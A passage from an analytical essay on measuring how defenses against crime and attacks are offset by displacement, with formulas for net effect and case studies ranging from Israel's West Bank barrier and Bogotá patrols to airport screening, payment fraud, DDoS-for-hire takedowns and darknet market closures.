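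Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, split the unguarded blocks into near ones, within three blocks of a guarded building, and far ones. They then compared only blocks in the same neighborhood that had the same number of thefts in each month before the attack. Thefts on near blocks rose by 0.061 a month relative to far blocks, while guarded blocks did not differ detectably from far ones. Much of the original effect could therefore have come from a rise in thefts on nearby streets.

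Donohue and colleagues did not consider this conclusive. In two of the three neighborhoods, most of the matched blocks had no thefts before the attack, so the guards had little to prevent. In one neighborhood, more than a third of about 200 officers had to switch to guard duty. Thefts on nearby streets may have risen because fewer officers patrolled them, even if no thief moved.

Distant comparison groups are usually less similar to the defended place than its neighbors are. In Israel, the distant localities had only a third of the north's theft rate before the barrier, so the estimate depends on whether one assumes equal changes in number or in percentage. But *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) notes that neighbors are also often the ones affected by spillover. A synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of undefended places that together resemble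 the defended one, does not necessarily help. According to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), it can be more biased than difference-in-differences if the spillover falls on the places with the most weight.

An analyst who doesn't know how far attackers will go can sort undefended targets into rings by distance from the defense, such as 0 to 20 miles and 20 to 40 miles, and estimate the effect in each. Butts shows that this removes the bias as long as the outermost targets, which serve as the comparison group, are unaffected. Distance can also be measured in other ways, such as the number of links between two points in a network. To check for displacement, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises choosing an area that offenders have a reason to move to and that is similar in size to the defended one. In a much larger area, the displaced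 crimes may be hard to detect among all the others.

### Other checks

An analyst can forecast harm at each place from its own past and compare the forecast with what happened, without using a comparison group. The Mexican study of tracking devices relied on the same idea. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) applied it to the Buenos Aires data. In August 1994, thefts per block were 0.049 below forecast on guarded blocks and 0.035 below on blocks one street away, but 0.064 above forecast two blocks away and 0.041 above farther out. Comparing guarded blocks only with those one street away showed no reliable benefit, probably because the blocks one street away had become safer too.

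Across all 876 blocks, there were about 25 more thefts a month than forecast. Displacement cannot explain most of this increase. The guarded blocks and those one street away together had about 7 fewer thefts than forecast, while the remaining blocks had about 33 more. Even if every prevented theft had moved to the remaining blocks, about 26 of the extra thefts there would be unexplained. Fewer patrols may explain some of them, and so may a poor forecast, since the data began only in April.

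Forecasts can also be noisy. Celli and colleagues simulated a policy in 200 US counties whose benefits spread to neighboring counties. When the analyst wrongly treated most of those neighbors as unaffected, the comparison method underestimated the policy's average effect of 0.77 across all counties by more than half. The forecasts were nearly right on average, but individual estimates were typically off by about 0.55.

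A defender who controls the rollout can also check for inflation by varying the share of targets that get the defense. Suppose 100 shops each have one burglary a year, a new lock stops every burglary at the shop that has it, and half the prevented burglaries move to shops without it. If 10 shops have locks, 5 burglaries move to the other 90, and the gap between the groups is 1.06 burglaries per shop. If 50 have locks, 25 burglaries move to the other 50, and the gap is 1.5. The lock is equally effective in both cases, so the gap widens because of displacement. A gap that shrinks as more shops get locks suggests diffusion. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) provides a test for online experiments that doesn't require the experimenter to know how one group affects the other.

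The remaining check is to add up harm across every place and method that attackers might turn to. This avoids counting the same crime twice, but the total has to be complete. National car theft figures for Israel would have included the thefts that moved south but not any burglaries by former car thieves. A real effect can also be hard to see in the total if the defended route accounts for only a small part of it, as with the tracking program in Mexico.

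### Cleaning the estimate before discounting it

Applying a substitution rate to an estimate already inflated by displacement overstates the defense's benefit. An analyst who has only the north-south figure for the Israeli barrier, and learns that 62 percent of prevented thefts moved, might reduce 0.671 by 62 percent and report a net reduction of 0.26. If the two zones are treated as equal in population, the correct figure is 0.415 − 0.256, or 0.16. Replacing 0.671 with 0.415 stops the analyst from counting the displaced thefts as a benefit, but the analyst still has to subtract them because they occurred in the other zone.

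An analyst can also discount too much. A total over both zones already includes the thefts that moved, so reducing 0.16 by another 62 percent, to 0.06, would subtract those thefts twice. Before applying s, the analyst therefore needs to know whether a published figure compares defended targets with exposed ones, compares them with unexposed ones, or covers the whole system.

Sometimes the only figure available comes from a contaminated comparison, but the analyst has a credible substitution rate from elsewhere. Calling the measured effect M, and assuming again that the groups are equal in size and that all the displaced harm landed in the comparison group, the net effect is

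N = M(1 − s·r + d) / (1 + s·r − d)

With s = 0.62, r = 1 and d = 0, this formula reduces the barrier's measured effect from 0.671 to 0.16. If some of the displaced harm fell outside the comparison group, or the comparison group was larger than the defended one, the measured effect was less inflated and the formula overcorrects.

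## Choosing a substitution rate from past cases

Few analysts can measure the substitution rate, s, for their own defense, and none can before the defense exists, so they have to use a figure from past cases. In those cases, anywhere from none to nearly all of the prevented harm reappeared elsewhere. Several published figures that look like substitution rates also measure something else.

### How often researchers find displacement

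One of the broadest reviews is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Each evaluation had looked for at least one form of displacement or diffusion, and many had looked for several, which makes 572 examinations in all. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the results by form:

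| What offenders might change | Examinations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26 percent is how often researchers found displacement, so it can't be used as s, the share of crime that moved. If new locks push every burglar on a street into shoplifting, s is 100 percent, but a researcher who checks for all five forms of displacement finds only one of them, or displacement in 20 percent of examinations. An examination also counts as finding displacement if burglaries fall by 50 on the protected street and rise by two on the next one, although s is then only 4 percent.

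The counts are also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each examination had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies had designs too weak to establish either, and a few gave no data to support what they reported.

Displacement and diffusion are about equally common overall only because almost half of the examinations concerned place, where diffusion was more common. In the other four forms combined, researchers saw displacement in 28 percent of examinations and diffusion in 17 percent. If attackers are more likely to change their target or method than to move to a nearby place, an analyst should expect less diffusion than the overall figures suggest.

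Only 13 of the studies had the data to compare displacement to nearby places with the crime prevented in the target area. Where displacement occurred in these studies, it was smaller on average than the reduction. If all crimes count equally, s·r was usually below 1, so the measures still had a net benefit. An analyst can't infer from this whether s was closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

Two reviews from the 1990s have the same limitation. Eck found little or no displacement in 91 percent of 33 studies, but "little" included any amount smaller than the gain. Hesseling found none in 40 percent of 55 studies, so most reported at least some. The most reassuring count comes from the New Deal for Communities, a British program to improve poor neighborhoods. Researchers checked 383 zones bordering the treated areas and found diffusion in 23 percent, displacement in 2 percent and neither in the rest.

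### Extra police on high-crime streets

Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, but Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed 44 of them in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. In 16 studies, they could compare the treated area with both its surroundings and a control area. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. The changes in the surroundings tended toward diffusion but could have been due to chance. In a looser comparison of 36 studies, crime had usually fallen in both the treated areas and their surroundings. This comparison did not require a control area, so a general fall in crime would have produced the same result.

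Partly because of such findings, Bogotá doubled police patrols on some of its high-crime streets in 2016. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to turn the program into an experiment on 1,919 streets, each a stretch between two intersections (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). They randomly assigned the streets to eight months of extra patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and garbage collection, both, or neither. The counts that follow are from their 2019 working paper of the same title.

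On streets with extra patrols, police time rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169. Blattman and colleagues compared the treated streets with untreated ones more than 250 meters from any treated street, to keep displaced crime out of the comparison group. They estimated that the two programs, extra patrols and municipal services, together prevented about 101 crimes on the treated streets. Extra patrols seem to have added only 0.017 crimes per street within 250 meters, but there were more than 52,000 such streets. Including the smaller effect of municipal services, the total increase on nearby streets was 914 crimes. The net estimate is 813 more crimes, or about 2 percent of all crime reported in the city.

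Dividing 914 by 101 gives nine displaced crimes for each one prevented, which is not believable as a substitution rate. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the net change runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more. Total crime would have fallen by about 101 if no crime had moved and stayed the same if all of it had. Both outcomes lie well inside the interval, so an analyst can't use the trial to estimate where s falls between 0 and 1.

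The trial is more useful as evidence against large diffusion. The 2021 article rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 percent. Blattman and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, mostly of American studies, in which intensive policing reduced nearby crime by an average of 0.104 standard deviations, about the largest reduction the Bogotá results allow. They point out that the median study of this kind has fewer than 30 high-crime places in each group, and that some studies measure effects only one or two blocks away. A study of that size would be unlikely to detect an extra 0.017 crimes per street.

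Police who spend longer on some streets have less time for others, which may have affected the results in Buenos Aires. In Bogotá, the other streets lost only about a minute of patrol a day. Blattman and colleagues estimate that an extra hour a day prevents about 0.1 crimes per street over the eight months. At that rate, losing a minute a day would add less than 0.002 crimes per street, about a tenth of the increase they found. They also warn that a simpler analysis of the same data would have greatly exaggerated the displacement. Neighboring streets tend to end up in the same comparison group, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated streets would.

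Across treated and nearby streets, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is significant at the 10 percent level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street tries another because he still wants money, while someone whose anger passes without violence may have no reason to attack anyone later. J-PAL's summary, *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, calls the result for violent crime ambiguous.

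The fall in violent crime includes about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults, or 5 percent of the city's total. If those estimates are right, the program may have reduced harm while increasing the number of crimes. At the least, an analyst should not use a substitution rate taken from thefts for violent crime.

### Hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations

Airports in the United States began screening all passengers with metal detectors in early 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports that the economist William Landes estimated there would otherwise have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. That is a local effect of about 79 to 86 percent, but it isn't due to screening alone, because Landes's forecast also assumed that the chance of catching a hijacker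 would have stayed at its 1972 level. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught 60 percent of hijackers in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined how policies affected kinds of attack they did not target. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. For each of six policies, they added a term that switches on when the policy begins. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and led to both diffusion, as attacks on diplomats also fell, and substitution, as assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased.

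In the University of Alabama news article *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, Bocchino reports that Enders found a "1-1 substitution" from hijackings into other complex operations such as kidnappings, so metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. If so, the substitution rate s was about 1.

A later meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) seems to confirm this. According to a summary on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, tighter airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, averaged over five studies. The combined change was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the true effect was zero. Four of the five studies also used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are largely repeated analyses of the same years.

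The underlying estimates have no comparison group either. Enders and Sandler had only 20 quarters of data before universal screening and 64 after it. If terrorists had other reasons to kidnap more people after 1973, the method could have counted those kidnappings as an effect of metal detectors.

Dugan and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, and used the 828 from before 1986 to model the time until the next attempt. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less frequent. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies had significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. Many hijackers of the period wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, like the $200,000 that a man known as D. B. Cooper obtained in 1971. Such people were unlikely to turn to political assassination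 when airports installed metal detectors.

On this reading, the additional kidnappings and assassinations did not replace the hijackings that screening prevented, and s may have been close to zero. But the studies use different data, and failing to find a reduction in terrorist hijackings does not prove there was none. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors, which is a better test of whether the same attackers switched. They found both displacement and diffusion across attack types, targets and weapons.

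Embassy fortification provides some evidence on relative harm, r. Enders and Sandler found that it reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Bocchino explains that terrorists instead attacked embassy staff outside the grounds. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that the shift from attacking buildings to attacking people may have led to fewer incidents but more human harm. This suggests that s is below 1 and r is above 1, but gives no value for either.

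This evidence is too weak to support a precise rate. A systematic review of counterterrorism found almost no high-quality evaluations, according to a summary by Public Safety Canada, a government department. The hijacking case is a single disputed series of events from half a century ago, so it does not prove that terrorists always replace blocked attacks.

### Payment fraud

Chip cards made it much harder to copy a card and use the copy in a shop, but a chip doesn't help when someone types a stolen card number into a website. European law later required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so customers must confirm their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Criminals can get around this by tricking customers into approving the payment themselves.

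The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* has the most detailed official figures for Europe. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17 percent from 2023. Fraudulent credit transfers, in which money goes directly from one account to another, rose by 24 percent to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4 percent to €1.3 billion. Most card fraud took place in remote payments, although people made most card payments in person. Fraudsters tricked the payer in more than half of fraudulent credit transfers by value. According to Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, that share had risen sharply since 2023.

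Substitution would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't give a value for s. The EBA and ECB figures start in 2022, after both defenses were in place, so they include no earlier period for comparison. People also shop online far more than they did when chip cards arrived, so remote fraud would have grown even if no card counterfeiter had changed methods.

The direction of the latest shift depends on whether fraud is measured by the value of fraudulent payments or by losses. The figures above are for value, which grew much faster for credit transfers than for cards. But losses rose faster for cards, by 29 percent compared with 16 percent for credit transfers, according to a press release from the EBA (2025).

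Card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication, have a fraud rate about 17 times higher than domestic card payments. This comparison is also contaminated. Some of the gap may exist because authentication stopped fraud inside the EEA, and some because criminals moved outside it. Cross-border payments may also have been riskier to begin with. The ratio alone does not show how much each factor contributed, so it does not measure L or s.

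More recent national totals show payment fraud rising year on year, which is compatible with any value of s because fraud might have risen faster without the defenses. In Austria, it cost €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to provisional central bank figures (OeNB, 2026). That was 12 percent more than a year earlier but well below the €70 million of the second half of 2025. Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

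The European data are more informative about r. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 but only 38 percent of those from card fraud. If a criminal takes €100 through a tricked transfer instead of a stolen card, the total loss is the same and r is 1. But at these average shares, the customers' loss rises from €38 to €85, so r is about 2.2 for customers and about 0.24 for banks and everyone else. A bank that judges authentication only by its own losses could see a large improvement while its customers lose more.

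Whether tricking the payer counts as substitution depends on what the estimate covers, as with the bakery's skylight. If the estimate covers only payments that criminals make with stolen details, losses from tricked payers belong in s. If it covers all fraudulent payments from a customer's account, those losses reduce L instead.

### The range of past cases

The table sets these cases beside the car-theft studies. Where nobody has estimated s, it gives the nearest available measure.

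| Defense | Source | s or nearest measure | r | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, lighting, cameras | Guerette and Bowers | Displacement in 26% of examinations; on average less than the gain in 13 studies | Not measured | Many studies, often with weak designs |
| Focused policing | Bowers and colleagues | No reliable change nearby; leans toward diffusion | Not measured | 16 studies with control areas |
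| Patrols and services in Bogotá | Blattman and colleagues | Compatible with 0 to 1; thefts seem likelier to move than violence | Not measured | Large randomized trial, too imprecise to give s |
| Advertised car trackers in Mexico | Gonzalez-Navarro | 18% in the 2013 analysis; almost complete in the 2008 one | 1 if all thefts count equally | Good for the same models, weak for others |
| Hidden car trackers in the US | Ayres and Levitt | Diffusion much larger than displacement | Not measured | One study of 57 cities |
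| West Bank barrier (car theft) | Getmansky and colleagues | About half to nearly all | 1 if all thefts count equally | Good comparison group, but sensitive to assumptions |
| Airport metal detectors | Enders and Sandler; Dugan and colleagues | About 1 on one reading, near 0 on the other | Unknown | Old data, no comparison group |
| Embassy fortification | Enders and Sandler; NSF | Possibly below 1 | Probably above 1 | Direction only |
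| Payment authentication in Europe | EBA and ECB | Unknown | From cards to transfers: 1 in total, about 2.2 for customers | Detailed totals, no "before" period |

It makes more sense to base s on the past cases that most resemble the one at hand than to average the whole column. The average would be meaningless because the entries measure different things and the attackers had very different reasons to move.

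### What raises or lowers the rate

The substitution rate s is higher when demand survives the defense. Israeli garages still wanted parts after the barrier went up, and southern gangs supplied them. Blattman and colleagues cite research showing that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to nearby municipalities when the authorities increased enforcement. People are more likely to stop when the crime depends on an easy opportunity instead of lasting demand. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a London neighborhood where street closures and intensive policing disrupted a prostitution market. Many of the women had taken up the work only because it was an easy way to earn money, and they gave it up when it became harder.

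The rate also depends on how near the alternatives are and how similar the skills they require are. An experiment in India, also cited by Blattman and colleagues, found that drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads, which takes almost no effort. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that the dealers had moved to another drug market, but that market sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers turned up there. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no sign of an increase in a range of other crimes the offenders might have tried.

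Organized attackers usually have the resources to switch, but gangs can also hinder switching by defending their territory against newcomers. This doesn't lower s if the established gang expands to fill the gap, as apparently happened in southern Israel.

Partial coverage raises s when attackers can see which targets have the defense, and may produce diffusion when they can't, as the two car-tracker programs suggest. Extending a defense to every close substitute leaves attackers only less convenient or less rewarding alternatives. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that robbers switched to banks, which are much harder to rob.

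These factors can conflict. Terrorists may be highly motivated but have few people who can carry out a different kind of attack, while shoplifters can switch easily but may not care enough to do so. Working out what a particular blocked attacker would do next, and what that would require, is therefore more useful than counting the factors on each side.

### Why published cases may be unrepresentative

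Published counts may understate displacement because researchers can find it only where they look. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders may move to another jurisdiction that shares no data, or to crimes that are hard to detect or that victims seldom report, such as internet fraud and shoplifting. In Bogotá, victims reported only about a quarter of crimes other than homicide. If displaced crimes are less serious than the originals, they are also less likely to appear in police records.

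Selection could also push the estimates up, because the cases with a numerical s are probably not a random sample of defenses. Only about half of the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers started with examined displacement or diffusion, and researchers may have been more likely to check when they suspected a problem. A sudden rise in kidnappings or in car theft across a boundary attracts more attention than no change does.

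The past cases are also mostly ones in which the defense worked, because researchers cannot estimate the share of prevented crimes that moved if the defense prevented hardly any, as in Bogotá. Attackers have more reason to move away from a defense that stops most of them than from one that stops a few, so a rate measured on a strong defense may be too high for a weak one.

Finally, most of the evidence concerns ordinary crime, in which many offenders are opportunists. An average over thousands of burglaries and thefts is a poor guide to a small number of determined people who could do great harm. The cases in the table show what can happen with such people, but they don't give a reliable frequency.

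### Stating a range

Suppose a city wants to post guards at the ten subway stations with the most phone thefts, and expects the guards to halve thefts there, so L is 0.5. Here s is probably high, because the thieves sell the phones, the next station is a few minutes away, and anyone can see where the guards are. The closest cases in the table are the Mexican trackers and the Israeli barrier, since those thieves also stole for resale and could see which targets to avoid.

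A pickpocket can change stations more easily than a Mexican car thief could change states, so the analyst might set the lower end of s at 0.3, above the 18 percent from the Mexican case. The upper end might be 0.9, near the top of the range for the barrier. Phones at the next station are worth about the same, so r is about 1. Some thieves may think there are guards at other stations too, so d might be from 0 to 0.2. These are judgments, and the analyst should record the reason for each so that others can disagree with a specific number.

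The static estimate is a 50 percent reduction. With the least favorable values, the net reduction is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 5 percent of the original thefts at the ten stations. With the most favorable, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3 + 0.2), or 45 percent. These are outer limits rather than a confidence interval, because they assume that the uncertain values are either all at their least favorable or all at their most favorable. If r were also uncertain, the analyst would need to consider whether high values of s and r tend to occur together.

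The analyst can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose the guards are worth their cost only if they reduce thefts by at least 20 percent of the original number at those stations. Then 0.5 × (1 − s·r + d) must be at least 0.2, so s·r − d must be no more than 0.6. The city therefore only needs to judge whether more than about 60 percent of the prevented thefts are likely to come back, after allowing for diffusion. If everyone puts that share between 10 and 40 percent, arguing over the exact value won't change the decision.

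Here s ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, which is wide enough to matter. The middle value, 0.6, gives a net effect of 20 percent if diffusion is ignored. Reporting only that figure would hide the possibility that the guards might achieve more than twice as much, or almost nothing. The city could instead post guards at a few of the stations first and count thefts at the stops where the pickpockets would most likely go next.

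## Estimating how soon attackers adapt

If the city counts phone thefts a week after it posts guards at subway stations, many pickpockets will not have settled on another station yet. The guards will seem to prevent more theft than they would over a year, because some thefts are only delayed. An analyst therefore needs to know how fast substitution grows as well as how large it becomes. The best evidence on speed comes from police action against criminal websites, after which attacks and sales often recovered within weeks.

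### Averaging the net effect over time

A simple assumption is that substitution grows fastest at the start and then levels off:

s(t) = s_max(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time since the defense took effect, s_max is the long-run substitution rate, and τ is the time substitution takes to reach 63 percent of that rate. Substitution reaches 95 percent of it after 3τ.

Leaving out diffusion, the net effect at time t is L(1 − s(t)·r). To average it over a horizon T, the analyst replaces s(t) with its average from 0 to T. Over that period e^(−t/τ) averages (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)), so the average net effect is

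L[1 − s_max·r(1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)))]

These are the results for a defense with L = 0.9, s_max·r = 0.6 and τ = 3 months:

| Horizon | Average net effect |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% |
| 3 months | 70% |
| 1 year | 49% |
| 2 years | 43% |
| Long run | 36% |

A one-month evaluation would produce an estimate more than twice the long-run benefit. Even the one-year average of 49 percent is higher than the 37 percent effect at the end of that year. The average is the right figure for judging whether the first year was worth its cost, but deciding whether to pay for a second year requires a figure close to 36 percent.

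The delay prevents a fixed amount of additional harm, L·s_max·r·τ, however long the defense stays in place. Here that amount equals about 1.6 months of the route's original harm. This may justify a cheap temporary measure, but it adds little to the case for one that has to last ten years.

Evaluators also learn little about the long run from a short evaluation. In the first weeks s(t) is close to s_max·t/τ, so they can estimate only the ratio of s_max to τ from the data. If s_max·r were 0.3 and τ were 1.5 months, the average over the first month would be 83 percent, almost the same as before, but the average over a year would be 66 percent instead of 49.

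Attackers may instead wait and then switch all at once. If they switch after three months, the average over a year is still about 49 percent, but a one-month evaluation would measure the full 90 percent and detect no substitution. The shape of the curve therefore matters much less over a long horizon than in a short evaluation.

### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and some customers use them to knock opponents out of online games. Many booters use a method called reflection, in which they forge the victim's address on small requests to badly configured servers, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers count these attacks by running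 decoy servers, or honeypots, that booters mistake for usable ones.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) combined honeypot counts with the running totals that booters display on their own sites. It modeled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and a rising trend, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions. These periods matched police actions, court cases and the closure of a forum section where booters advertised. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger police campaign using two honeypot networks, alerts from a network security company and booters' own totals.

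| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Average fall over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1% |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6% |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most | 2–5% |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | About 0 |

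The last column assumes that attacks were at their expected level for the rest of the year. If an evaluation of the December 2022 seizures had stopped after six weeks, it would have reported a fall almost nine times as large as the yearly average. All these figures cover attacks from booters in general, including booters the police left alone, so they are already net effects.

The two large operations led to different kinds of substitution. Three big booters dominated the market until December 2018, when the FBI closed two of them. As the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60 percent of it. In December 2022, the two largest booters escaped seizure but did not take over the customers of those that closed. Attacks recovered because small new booters appeared. Of the 48 booters that lost their domains, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours, but the revived sites attracted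 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals.

The durations are less certain than they appear in the table. Both teams chose the start and end of each effect partly by looking at where the counts dipped. Vu and colleagues describe their six weeks as about the same as the recovery in 2018, which Collier and colleagues put at ten weeks. Attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation, and that fall was statistically significant in two of the four datasets. Some of the drop in December 2022 may therefore have been seasonal.

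A new round of seizures may not gain police another six weeks. All 11 booters that lost their domains in May 2023 returned, and total attacks barely changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had already driven out the less committed operators. The campaign has continued, with 53 more domains seized in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

An operation can also provoke new attacks. In the four weeks after the Webstresser seizure, attacks on targets in the Netherlands were 146 percent above their expected level, probably as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Counting only these attacks would have made the seizure appear to backfire, and excluding them would have overstated its benefit.

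### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites, reached through anonymity software, where people buy drugs and other illegal goods, mostly with Bitcoin. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) uses 133 million Bitcoin transactions to track 24 closures between 2013 and 2019. Police raids caused nine of the closures, and in twelve the operators stole their users' money. Total trade across the markets recovered in an average of nine days and a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of the closed market's users trading elsewhere was 85 percent of the number who would normally have returned to it. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same market.

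The nine-day figure is rough because ElBahrawy and colleagues judged recovery from moving averages of weekly trade. The share of trade that moved may be higher than the share of users, since the median trade on the closed market had been $263 for users who moved and $74 for those who did not.

The effect of one police operation lasted longer. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) used buyer feedback to estimate sales on five large markets between January 2014 and March 2015. Operation Onymous closed three of these markets in November 2014. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, and then climbed well past their earlier level.

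An evaluation that ended after eight weeks would have found a clear success. Sales were down, and the benefit had spread to markets the police had not acted against. Displacement would have seemed negligible, because only 7 percent of dealers from the closed markets had appeared on the remaining ones. Four weeks later that figure was still only 8 percent, although sales had recovered. Dealers may have changed their names, or others may have taken over their customers. Tracking individuals would have greatly underestimated the substitution rate, as with the car thieves in northern Israel.

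The data were too irregular for statistical tests. The markets had also been growing before the operation, so sales could exceed their old level and still be lower than they would have been without the operation. An analyst should measure recovery against the expected trend, as the booter studies do, rather than against the last figure before the defense.

### What sets the delay

Attackers have to notice a defense before they can adapt to it. A website seizure is easy to notice, but one customer's software was still sending attack requests to a seized booter months later. Attackers should take longer to notice a defense that makes attacks fail with no visible sign, because they may blame bad luck or their own mistakes.

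Attackers may then need to retool. After the first wave of domain seizures in 2022, booter operators took a median of eight hours from registering a new domain to getting the site working. Nine booters lost their domains in both waves, and their median the second time was one hour. The sample is too small for a reliable comparison, but operators had good reason to be better prepared the second time. A delay measured when attackers first meet a defense may therefore overestimate how long they will take to adapt when they meet it again.

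Some people never adapt, even when the change looks easy. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. So a small obstacle can lower s_max as well as delay substitution.

Attackers switch faster when a substitute is ready. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized booter sites visited more than one of them, which suggests these users already knew of alternatives. In southern Israel, where gangs were already stealing cars, thefts began to rise within about a month of work starting on the barrier. But the substitute must also have room for them. After some takedowns, small booters stopped working properly because too many new customers arrived at once.

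Attackers adapt faster when they share information. Booters announce their new addresses on the messaging service Telegram. After the drug market Archetyp was shut down, users filled a forum with advice on closing accounts and resetting identities. GI-TOC, a research organization that studies organized crime, describes recovery from such closures as now routine. The longest effect in the booter table came from closing a section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, where customers compared services and sellers advertised. The closure made booters harder to find, although police seized none.

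Police can also exploit the search for a substitute. When the market AlphaBay closed in July 2017, many of its users went to Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly monitoring. Activity on forums about a third market, Dream Market, peaked a week after Hansa closed too, according to *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019). Before the 2022 booter seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found that the fakes drew visitors for only about a week, but that people on HackForums became more afraid of arrest. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the same research, gives the aim as keeping the market from ever feeling stable. If only committed criminals still use booters, that counts as a success even if some attacks continue.

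People who have not yet launched an attack have no habits or contacts to fall back on. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people in Britain that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new users out. Attacks on British targets began to rise again within a few months of the campaign's end, so an evaluation that covered only the campaign period would have missed the increase.

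### Quick switching and slow innovation

Moving to a service that already exists may take days, while developing a new method can take months or years, so a single τ cannot describe both. In the booter market, some customers moved to other services as soon as the FBI seized sites in December 2018, but a shift to another kind of attack became visible only from the following March.

An analyst can give each kind of substitution its own long-run rate and speed, and add the two. Suppose L is still 0.9, quick switching eventually brings back 20 percent of the prevented harm with a τ of two weeks, and innovation brings back another 40 percent with a τ of two years. The net effect falls from 90 percent to 69 percent in two months. A month later it is 68 percent, so on a plot it would seem to have settled. But it keeps falling, to 58 percent at one year and 44 percent at three years, and eventually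 approaches 36 percent.

A flat curve after the first few months is therefore good evidence only about quick switching. To estimate slower adaptation, the analyst has to ask what attackers would need to build and whether anyone is building it. For a safeguard on an AI model, that includes asking how long it will be before anyone can download and run an equally capable model.

### When attackers learn to beat the defense

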